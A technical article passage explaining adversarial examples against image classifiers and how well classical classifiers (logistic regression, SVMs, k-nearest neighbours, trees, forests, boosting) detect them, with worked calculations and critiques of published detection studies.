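# Detecting adversarial examples with classical machine-learning classifiers

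## Adversarial examples and what it means to detect them

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "bus" or emails into "spam" and "legitimate". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet the classifier may assign the wrong category with high confidence. The classifier under attack is called the target model. In most of the research it is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic with weights set during training.

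One response to adversarial examples is to add a detector, a separate rule or model that labels each input as clean or adversarial so that the system can reject the adversarial ones. Researchers have often used additional deep networks as detectors. An option that requires less computation is to use one of six older methods available in common software libraries: decision trees, boosted trees, k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines. How well these methods detect adversarial examples depends mostly on which numerical features of each input they are given.

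The problem of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" about a decade later, in their work on image networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls these evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model but not its training data.

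### How large is a small change?

Write x for the clean input, as a list of numbers (for an image, pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1), and f(x) for the category that the target model assigns to it. An adversarial example is then an input

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size under a stated distance measure, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors for image networks, uses essentially this definition. The definition assumes that the model classified x correctly and that the perturbation doesn't change the true category. Without a budget, the attacker could erase the picture's content, and a wrong answer would then not be evidence of a flaw in the model.

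Two distances are commonly used to measure how much an attacker has changed an input. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker shifts each of them by 0.03. The L∞ distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If the attacker instead shifts only one pixel, by 0.06, the L2 distance is still 0.06 but the L∞ distance doubles to 0.06. An L∞ limit of 0.03 therefore allows the small change to every pixel but not the larger change to one, while an L2 limit of 0.06 allows both. Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

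For real images, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) follows a common benchmark and sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

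In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, w·x, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ distance stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 9.8, which can take a model from near-certainty in one category to near-certainty in the other. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative changes cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

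A perturbation does harm by aligning with the target model's weights. A detector that receives only the image has no direct access to those weights, which suggests that detection will be difficult.

### How attackers find the change

The gradient is a deep network's counterpart to a linear model's weights. It gives the rate at which the network's error changes as each input number increases. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it.

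The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error: x' = x + ε·sign(gradient). With ε = 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step many times with smaller changes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, then clipped the result to stay within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same procedure but starts from a random point within that limit, often with several restarts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found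 that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary is the perpendicular, which a formula gives exactly. For a network, the method approximates the boundary as flat near the current point, moves the point to that approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It finally lengthens the total change by 2% to push the input across the real boundary.

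The Carlini-Wagner attack finds δ by minimising its size plus a constant c times a penalty that falls to zero once the attacker's chosen category outscores all the others. It tries different values of c to find a small one that still works. Raising a further setting, κ, makes the network misclassify by a wider margin but requires a larger change.

The boundary attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs only the model's final label. It starts with an image of random noise that the model already puts in a wrong category, then takes small random steps towards the original picture, keeping a step only if the label remains wrong. The standard forms of FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all use gradients.

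An attacker who cannot query the target or obtain its gradients can still build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the target. This effect is called transfer. Fenaux and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic threat because companies usually keep their models' weights secret and can limit queries.

The attacks differ in how much they disturb the input. FGSM normally spends the whole budget on every pixel, whereas DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack try to make the change as small as they can. Brendel and colleagues compared four of them by the median squared change per input number, giving FGSM the smallest ε that worked on each image:

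| Attack | Needs gradients | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-19 network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | yes | 0.042 | 0.000025 | 0.0000010 |
| DeepFool | yes | 0.0043 | 0.0000058 | 0.00000019 |
| Carlini-Wagner | yes | 0.0022 | 0.0000075 | 0.00000057 |
| Boundary attack | no | 0.0036 | 0.0000056 | 0.00000029 |

FGSM has the largest perturbations in every column, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise found them about five times larger than DeepFool's. The order of the other three attacks is less certain. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported an average L2 distance of 0.17 for their own attack, aimed at the easiest wrong category, and 0.85 for DeepFool. Converted to the same unit, the table's figures from Brendel and colleagues are roughly 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.13 for DeepFool. The two papers used the same network design and nearly agree on Carlini-Wagner, but their DeepFool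 figures differ more than sixfold. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and reported means, while Brendel and colleagues used a public library and reported medians. Either difference may matter, and the uncertainty also applies to any detection rate reported "against DeepFool".

### Six ways of reaching a decision

A classical classifier receives a fixed list of numbers about each input, called features, and returns a label. To act as a detector, it trains on examples labelled "clean" or "adversarial". For example, it could receive two features per image, roughness (how sharply neighbouring pixels differ) and confidence (the score the target model gives its top category).

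Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant b, and converts the total z = w·x + b into a probability between 0 and 1 using the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The boundary between "clean" and "adversarial" is therefore a straight line when there are two features, or a flat surface when there are more. Such a model can treat rougher inputs as more suspicious, but it can't treat both unusually rough and unusually smooth inputs as suspicious unless someone supplies a feature for that.

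A support vector machine (SVM), in its simplest form, also draws a flat border. It chooses the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the two groups of training examples, with a penalty for examples that fall on the wrong side. The examples that determine the border are called support vectors. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, allows the border to curve. The SVM computes a new input's similarity to each support vector and adds up the results, with positive weights for adversarial support vectors and negative weights for clean ones. It then adds a constant and classifies the input as adversarial if the total is positive.

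K-nearest neighbours needs hardly any training because it just stores the examples. For a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and takes a majority vote of their labels. If k is 5 and four of the neighbours are adversarial, it labels the input "adversarial". Every feature counts towards the distance, so one with a large numerical range can outweigh the rest.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. For example, a tree might test whether confidence is below 0.7 and, if it is, whether roughness is above 0.1. Each path ends in a leaf, which assigns the majority label of the training examples that reached it. At each step of training, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the two labels. A tree that grows without limit can fit the quirks of its training set.

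Random forests reduce that problem by averaging many trees. Each tree trains on a random resample of the examples, and each split must use a feature from a random subset. The trees therefore make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

Boosting builds its trees in sequence. The first tree, usually a small one, makes a rough prediction. Each later tree trains on the errors that remain, and the final score is the sum of all the trees' contributions. Boosted trees can pick up faint patterns that a single tree misses, but with too many rounds they also fit noise.

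All of these methods have settings, such as the value of k or the number of trees, for which a library supplies defaults.

All six classifiers can be attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to attack kernel SVMs in 2013. The outputs of trees, forests, boosted trees and k-nearest neighbours change in steps, so gradient attacks have no slope to follow, but the boundary attack doesn't need one. An attacker can also try to fool a detector built from any of these methods.

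### Flagging an attack and surviving it

An attacker might alter a picture of a stop sign so that a network classifies it as a speed limit sign. A robust classifier would still label the picture "stop sign", but it need not reveal the attack. A detector would flag the picture as adversarial without having to identify the sign. Aldahdooh and colleagues make the same distinction between defences, which aim to give the clean and altered inputs the same category, and detectors, which aim to tell the two apart.

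Published accuracy figures are easy to misread because they can measure either how often a model classifies adversarial examples correctly or how often it detects them. "The SVM reached 90% on adversarial images" could mean either. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, but that figure measures correct classification, not detection. The two tasks are mathematically linked. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector for changes up to ε would yield a similarly robust, though impractically slow, classifier for changes up to ε/2.

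Two rates matter for detection. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate, meaning those that changed the target model's answer. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and 900 of them fool the network. If the detector flags 720 of those 900, its detection rate is 80%. If it also flags 10 of the 100 failed attacks, counting every altered image would give a rate of 73%. If it flags 50 of 1,000 clean images, its false alarm rate is 5%.

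Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial input has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the strict thresholds needed in practice, particularly where attacks are rare.

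All these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker attacks only the target model. An informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both the model and the detector at once. Aldahdooh and colleagues divide informed attackers into those who know the detector completely and those who know only its type and features and must build an approximation of it.

The term "white-box" is ambiguous about whether the attacker knows about the detector. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defences. Papers on detection, however, often use the term to mean full knowledge of the target model only, so the attacker may not know the detector exists. Detectors usually perform much worse against attackers who know about them.

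### What "without deep-network defences" can mean

Whether classical classifiers can detect adversarial examples without a deep-network defence has no single answer, because the phrase fits at least three different arrangements.

In the strictest version of the problem, the target model and the detector are both classical classifiers, with no neural network involved. The target might be a spam filter or a fraud model that works on tabular data. The field began with this setting. The attacker also faces different constraints here, because an altered program must still work and an altered email must still be readable. Biggio and Roli note that someone who alters malware must keep it functioning as malware.

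More often, a deep network is present only as the thing to protect. The detector receives the image, or statistics calculated from it, and never uses the network, so it can run without access to the network's weights, scores or even predicted labels. For example, Kherchouche and colleagues, whose method appears in Aldahdooh and colleagues' review, trained a binary classifier on measurements of how each pixel's brightness relates to its surroundings, since natural and manipulated pictures tend to differ in such statistics.

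Under the loosest reading, the classical classifier can take its features from inside the network. One design in the same review trains a series of SVMs, each on a compressed version of one layer's output. Another, by Monteiro and colleagues, gives a single SVM the outputs of two separate image classifiers, on the theory that different models make different mistakes on the same attack. Both make the final decision with a classical classifier, but deep networks do most of the feature extraction, and Monteiro's design requires running a second network. These designs may suit someone who wants to avoid training a deep detector, but they are of no use to someone who can access the target model only through a service that returns a label.

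## Training the six classifiers on raw inputs with default settings

The simplest detector uses only an image's pixels. Its training set contains clean images, labeled 0, and an attacked copy of each, labeled 1. Each image becomes a list of pixel values, and one of the six classifiers trains on those lists with the library's default settings. The test set contains new images and their attacked copies.

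No published study appears to have run this experiment on adversarial inputs with all six classifiers at their defaults, so the figures below are idealised calculations that give a fair idea of what would happen. They assume CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of 0.25 across pixel values, and an attack that moves every value up or down by the full budget of 8/255, about 0.031. They also assume that the pattern of changes in one image is unrelated to the pattern in the next. Real attacks are less regular than these assumptions imply.

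An image and its attacked copy have to be either both in the training set or both in the test set. If a clean test image has its attacked copy in the training set, that copy is almost certainly its nearest neighbour and has the opposite label. The next four neighbours will often be two other images and their attacked copies, whose votes cancel out, so k-nearest neighbours with k = 5 misclassifies the test image by three votes to two. Separating the pairs can therefore push a detector's accuracy below chance.

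### The defaults in scikit-learn

scikit-learn is a free Python library that includes all six methods. The table draws on its reference pages for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, *SVC* (the SVM), *KNeighborsClassifier*, *DecisionTreeClassifier*, *RandomForestClassifier* and *GradientBoostingClassifier*, the last in its version 1.1 edition. The letter d stands for the number of features.

| Classifier | Defaults that matter here | Effect on CIFAR-10 pixels |
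|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | L2 penalty with C = 1, at most 100 training iterations | 3,072 weights and a constant |
| SVM | RBF kernel, C = 1, γ = 1/(d × variance of the data) | γ = 1/192 |
| K-nearest neighbours | k = 5, equal votes, straight-line distance | every pixel counts equally |
| Decision tree | no depth limit, leaves as small as one example | tries all 3,072 pixels at each split |
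| Random forest | 100 trees, no depth limit, √d features per split | tries 55 pixels at each split |
| Boosted trees | 100 trees of depth 3, learning rate 0.1 | at most 700 splits in the whole model |

C controls how closely a logistic regression or an SVM fits its training data, and smaller values penalize large weights more strongly. The RBF kernel is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, and γ sets how quickly it falls. The learning rate multiplies each boosted tree's contribution, so a rate of 0.1 keeps each tree's effect on the prediction small.

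Default settings differ between libraries and can change between versions, so a paper that reports using them needs to name the library and the version. In version 0.22, scikit-learn raised the number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. It also changed the SVM's γ from 1/d to the present formula, which makes a large difference on pixel data. A change to logistic regression in scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), still in development in November 2026, replaces C with alpha = 1/C but leaves the default model the same.

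### Logistic regression finds nothing to weigh

Logistic regression gives image i a probability pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) of being adversarial. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise the average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) plus a penalty on large weights. In the notation of the development edition of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* page, with N training images and the default L2 penalty, the quantity to minimise is

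J = (1/N) Σ logloss(yᵢ, pᵢ) + (alpha/2N) ‖w‖².

Its gradient with respect to the weights is

(1/N) [Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ + alpha·w].

When w and b are zero, every image gets a probability of ½. A clean image xᵢ has label 0 and adds ½xᵢ to the sum, while its attacked copy has label 1 and adds −½(xᵢ + δᵢ). The images cancel in pairs, which leaves −½ Σ δᵢ. If the perturbations add up to zero over the training set, the gradient for w is zero. The gradient for b is also zero because there are as many attacked images as clean ones. J is convex, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum. The best weight vector is therefore zero, and the detector gives every image the same score.

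Logistic regression relies on a difference between the two classes' average images, and here there is none. This is true for any value of C, so tuning the penalty wouldn't help.

With a finite training set, the perturbations don't cancel exactly. Averaged over 1,000 image pairs, they leave a remainder of about 0.001 at each pixel, and the classifier fits its weights to it. It can do this because a hyperplane can almost always separate 2,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, however they are labeled. The detector may then do well on its training images but perform at chance on new ones, whose perturbations are unrelated to that remainder.

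### The default SVM treats an image and its copy as the same

For two images x and z, the RBF kernel is

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²).

For an image x and its attacked copy z, ‖x − z‖² = d × ε². Multiplying by the default γ cancels d and leaves ε² divided by the pixel variance, or (0.031/0.25)² ≈ 0.016, so the kernel value is exp(−0.016), about 0.98. For two unrelated images, the average squared difference per pixel is twice the variance, so the kernel value is about exp(−2), or 0.14. An attack therefore barely changes the SVM's measure of similarity, which depends almost entirely on what the image shows.

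The default C of 1 makes matters worse because it caps the weight of each support vector. If an image and its adversarial copy both carry the maximum weight, with opposite signs, together they add only 2 × (1 − 0.984), or about 0.03, to the gap between their scores. The SVM's training target is a gap of 2, from −1 on the clean side to +1 on the adversarial side. Ignoring the influence of other images, this would require a C of about 64. At C = 1 the SVM will have difficulty fitting even its training labels, and a larger C would mostly let it memorise them.

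Image size doesn't change the calculation, because d cancels. Rescaling each pixel to unit variance, a common preparation step, doesn't change it either, because it enlarges the perturbation and the differences in content by the same factor. With a larger budget of ε = 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits, and the same spread of pixel values, the similarity between an image and its perturbed copy drops to exp(−1), about 0.37. With the default γ that scikit-learn used before version 0.22, the kernel value at ε = 8/255 would be 0.999 for an image and its perturbed copy and 0.88 for two unrelated images, so even unrelated images would have a high similarity.

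### Nearest neighbours match the picture

The same imbalance affects k-nearest neighbours more directly. In these units, the squared distance is about 384 between two unrelated images and about 3 between an image and its attacked copy. The five nearest neighbours of a picture of a ship on blue water will be other pictures with large areas of blue, some clean and some attacked.

The vote leans towards "clean" whether or not the new image has been attacked. If a new clean image is at squared distance D² from a clean training image, its squared distance from that training image's attacked copy is on average D² + 3, because the perturbation adds a displacement in an unrelated direction. If the new image is attacked, the two squared distances become on average D² + 3 and D² + 6, so the clean training image is still closer. The detector therefore has a low false alarm rate, which could be mistaken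 for good performance, but its detection rate is equally low.

Some attacks return an image unchanged if the target model already misclassified it. Unless the experimenter removes these images, the training set will contain identical images with opposite labels. These duplicates can affect k-nearest neighbours because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, its predictions depend on the order of the training data when the kth and (k+1)th neighbours are equally distant but have different labels.

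### Trees test one pixel at a time

Each split in a decision tree compares one pixel with a threshold, and it helps only if it puts more attacked images on one side than on the other. Suppose the values at one pixel follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.25, and the attack raises that pixel in half the images and lowers it in the rest. The attack then moves nearly as many images above any threshold as below it. At the best threshold, the shares of clean and attacked images above it differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so a single split classifies about 50.1% of images correctly.

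Chance differences in the training set are larger than that. In about 50 of 1,000 pairs, the clean image and its attacked copy fall on opposite sides of a mid-range threshold. The numbers of upward and downward crossings typically differ by about seven pairs, or 0.7 percentage points. The training algorithm searches all 3,072 pixels for the most lopsided split, so the one it picks is almost certainly due to chance. With no depth limit, the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label. It then classifies every training image correctly but has almost no ability to classify new ones.

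Averaging 100 such trees in a random forest can't add a signal that the individual trees lack. Boosting is better suited to finding one, but each of its default trees applies at most three tests to an image, and the learning rate shrinks each tree's contribution.

An attack changes the relation between adjacent pixels. Neighbouring values in a photograph tend to be nearly equal, and a perturbation that raises one and lowers the other separates them by 0.06. To test whether two pixels a and b differ by more than 0.03, a tree has to divide the range of a into about thirty bands and test b separately within each. A single default boosted tree has eight leaves, which is too few for this. Logistic regression can't represent the test because the absolute difference between a and b isn't a weighted sum of them. Many detectors therefore take these differences as input features.

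### Where raw pixels are enough

All of these arguments depend on the perturbations varying from image to image and averaging out. In a universal perturbation, the attacker instead adds one fixed pattern to every image. This shifts the images' mean by exactly that pattern, which logistic regression can find.

The improvement is large. Testing any one pixel still gives only about 52.5% accuracy, because the shift of 0.031 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.25. But logistic regression combines all 3,072 pixels. If they varied independently, the two classes would be about seven standard deviations apart in the combined score, and a threshold halfway between them would classify more than 99.9% of images correctly. K-nearest neighbours also improves, because attacked images share the same displacement and are therefore now closer to the attacked copies in the training set than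 to the clean originals.

An attack on a linear target model can defeat a logistic regression detector but not necessarily the other classifiers. When FGSM attacks a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, it adds one pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7. With equal numbers of each digit, the perturbations sum to zero, so a logistic regression detector learns nothing. But all the attacked 3s move in the same direction, so an attacked 3 has other attacked 3s among its closest matches, and k-nearest neighbours could do well.

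Classifiers can also use a shortcut on MNIST, because the corners of its handwritten digit images are almost always pure black, with a value of 0. Attacks usually clip their results to the valid range, so they can brighten a black pixel but not darken it. With ε = 0.25, a tree that tests whether a corner pixel exceeds 0.1 will flag every image in which the attack brightened that pixel, and almost no clean images. If the attack brightens each such pixel half the time, independently, testing five of them catches about 97% of attacked images. Photographs have no region that is always black, so a high detection rate on MNIST is weak evidence that a classifier will detect attacks on photographs.

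Raw inputs may carry enough information to reveal an attack when many are tested together. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compared batches of inputs using the maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic is the largest difference between a function's average over one batch and its average over the other, across a family of functions defined by a kernel. They resampled the data repeatedly to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. On MNIST, Android apps and medical data, batches of about 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for a confident result.

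The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are altered. Averaging over a batch reduces the variation in content, but a detector that judges a single picture cannot average. To flag individual inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the target model with an extra "adversarial" category. The retrained model caught over 80% of adversarial examples on two of the three datasets, although they acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks defeat the method.

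### The nearest published experiments

Classifiers can perform well with default settings. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested scikit-learn classifiers at their defaults on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a collection of network connection records that includes intrusions. The SVM reached 98.08% accuracy with a false alarm rate of 1.23%. K-nearest neighbours, the random forest and the decision tree all exceeded 97%, and two forms of boosting scored 94 to 95%. These intrusions are not adversarial examples, since nobody had altered the records to fool a classifier. The intrusions differ from normal traffic in the recorded features themselves, and the raw-pixel experiment lacks such a difference.

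*Machine Beats Machine* (2022), by Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, comes closer. They used 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, some of them attacked with PGD. They trained on extracted features rather than raw pixels. These were a pretrained network's internal summary of the image, a histogram of grey levels, or the image's structural similarity (SSIM) to a plain white picture, which is a single number. They calculated each for the whole image and for two cropped strips.

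They trained logistic regression and CatBoost, a library for boosted trees, on the labelled images. CatBoost wasn't at its defaults: they set 150 rounds, a tree depth of ten and a special loss function. They also ran k-means, which ignores the labels and divides the images into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each image to the nearer of two centres and then moving each centre to the middle of its cluster. Their score is 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Results over the three versions of each image were:

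| Features | CatBoost | Logistic regression | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network summary | 0.0014–0.0181 | 0.0003–0.0228 | 1.0000 |
| SSIM | 0.0008–0.0179 | 0.0004–0.0195 | 1.0000 |
| Grey-level histogram | 0.0003–0.0018 | 0.0011–0.0031 | 1.0000 |

The best supervised result corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51, while k-means is perfect in all nine cases. Rožanec and colleagues conclude that clustering is the promising approach.

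The SSIM row makes that conclusion hard to accept. SSIM gives one number per image, so if k-means separates the classes perfectly, some cut-off has every attacked image on one side and every clean image on the other. Logistic regression on a single feature ranks the images by that feature, in ascending or descending order, and either ranking scores 1 because the measure ignores direction. Logistic regression's score of 0.02 on the same data must therefore come from an error in the labels, in how the study combined its ten test folds, or in how it calculated the score. A boosted tree should also have found the cut-off with its first split.

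Further results in the same paper suggest that the classes were easy to separate. Rožanec and colleagues also ran DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups images that lie close together and sets aside isolated ones as noise. On SSIM, it recovered the two classes with at most one image misplaced. On the histograms, it found one cluster and 603 to 621 noise points. Rožanec and colleagues count this as a failure, but the number of noise points is close to 597, half of the 1,194 images. If half the images were attacked, DBSCAN had put nearly all of one class in the cluster and nearly all of the other in the noise. The reported agreement with the true labels, 0.90 to 0.96 out of 1, is consistent with this.

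SSIM is also well suited to these pictures because they are smooth product photographs. When a picture is compared with a plain white image, SSIM depends only on the picture's local brightness and local variation. In a perfectly smooth patch, speckle of ±8/255 lowers the variation term from 1 to about 0.48 with the usual constants.

The near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence that supervised classifiers fail. The perfect scores are also poor evidence that clustering detects adversarial examples in general, because the paper covers only one product and one attack, gives no perturbation budget, and describes the changes as evident to the human eye. For PGD, it cites a paper on a universal version of the attack. If the factory images all received the same pattern, they are the easy case, where even raw pixels are enough for detection.

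Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, a master's project at Georgia State University, compared four of the six classifiers on the same feature. It smoothed each ImageNet picture with a filter and measured how much the five highest confidence scores of a network called MobileNet changed. The detectors were thus neither independent of a network nor at default settings, since Gao tuned them. Their detection rates were:

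| Attack and filter | K-nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, median filter | 56% | 68% | 62% | not tested |
| FGSM, Wiener filter | 36% | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| BIM, median filter | 40% | 42% | 48% | not tested |
| BIM, Wiener filter | 56% | 58% | 56% | 74% |

The SVM did best wherever Gao tested it, but the comparison is weak evidence that it is the better classifier. The attacked images came from a set of 100 originals, half of them for testing, and every rate is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 test images. The standard error would then be about seven percentage points, larger than many of the gaps between classifiers. Gao also reports no false alarm rate, so a classifier could have come out ahead by flagging more images overall, including clean ones.

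## Classifiers trained on measured image statistics

Steganography hides a message in an image by changing its pixels slightly, often by a single brightness level. Steganalysis looks for such messages, and its methods also apply to adversarial examples. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have nearly equal values, so small, unrelated changes alter the differences between neighbours far more than they alter the pixel values.

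Suppose the differences between neighbouring pixels in a smooth patch of sky have a variance of 4 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, each change has a variance of 64. A difference between two pixels includes both changes, so its variance rises by 128, to 132. Changes of ±1 raise it only from 4 to 6. The variance of the pixel values themselves is much larger, about 4,000 at the standard deviation assumed earlier for CIFAR-10, so changes of ±8 raise it by less than 2%.

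Squaring the differences also makes them usable by a linear classifier. Logistic regression fails on raw pixels because upward and downward changes cancel, but a squared difference increases on average whichever way the pixels change.

This method works less well in textured areas. In a picture of gravel, neighbour differences might have a variance of 400, and changes of ±1 would raise it by only 0.5%. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels changing independently. If each change has variance σ² and the changes to two neighbours have correlation r, they add 2σ²(1 − r) to the variance of the difference. An attacker who changes neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount brings r close to 1, so the variance barely rises.

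### Early detectors: principal components and a linear filter

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image as a set of weights on patterns, ordered from those that explain the most variation in the training images to those that explain very little. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) divided each weight by its standard deviation over the training set and used the variance of the last weights as their only feature. On CIFAR-10, the last weights were those from the 2,500th to the 3,072nd. For FGSM, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00, 0.93 and 0.92, respectively.

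Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to the black borders of the digit images. The borders barely vary, so the last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, and dividing by such a small spread greatly magnifies any brightening. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that every FGSM digit was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

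On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference when they used their own attack. The attack's average L2 distance was about 0.17, or typically 0.8 brightness levels per pixel value, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM attack had changed every value by 10 levels.

The two papers also report conflicting results on evasion. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a penalty to the attack to keep the variance normal, and the attack then failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by changing the earlier components and leaving the last ones unchanged.

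In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues adapted a filter from early steganalysis. It predicts each pixel as half the sum of its four side neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal neighbours. The detector averages the prediction errors, giving more weight to smooth areas, and compares the resulting score with a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST digits and saw no false alarms in testing.

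Against PGD, the filter detected no attacks at ε = 0.05, 53% at 0.10, 98% at 0.15 and all of them from 0.20 upward. It did much worse when the target was a network trained on attacked images with their correct labels, detecting 5% at ε = 0.30 and 85% at 0.40. Schöttle and colleagues observed that attacks on this network changed pixels more uniformly, which brings the pixels closer to the values the filter predicts.

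### SPAM and SRM

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied two established sets of steganalysis features to ImageNet photographs. The smaller set, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), has 686 features.

SPAM starts by subtracting each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. A row with values 100, 101, 101 and 103 gives the differences −1, 0 and −2. SPAM then estimates how likely each difference is, given the two before it. In this row, −2 follows the pair −1, 0. It considers only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities. It repeats the calculation in all eight directions, then averages the horizontal and vertical results and, separately, the diagonal ones, which gives two sets of 343 values, or 686 in total.

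In a smooth patch, random changes of ±8 reduce these probabilities by about half. Two neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions half the time, which shifts their difference by 16 levels and takes it outside the range from −3 to 3.

The spatial rich model (SRM) extends this to 34,671 features. Each of its 45 predictors estimates a pixel from its surroundings. The prediction error is called a residual. Some predictors are weighted sums, and others take the smallest or largest of up to five residuals. SRM rounds the residuals to a coarse scale, caps the large ones, and counts how often each sequence of four adjacent values occurs in the image.

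Liu and colleagues gave these features to an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants. If m₁ and m₀ are the average feature vectors of adversarial and clean images, and S is the covariance matrix within the classes, a discriminant uses the weights

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

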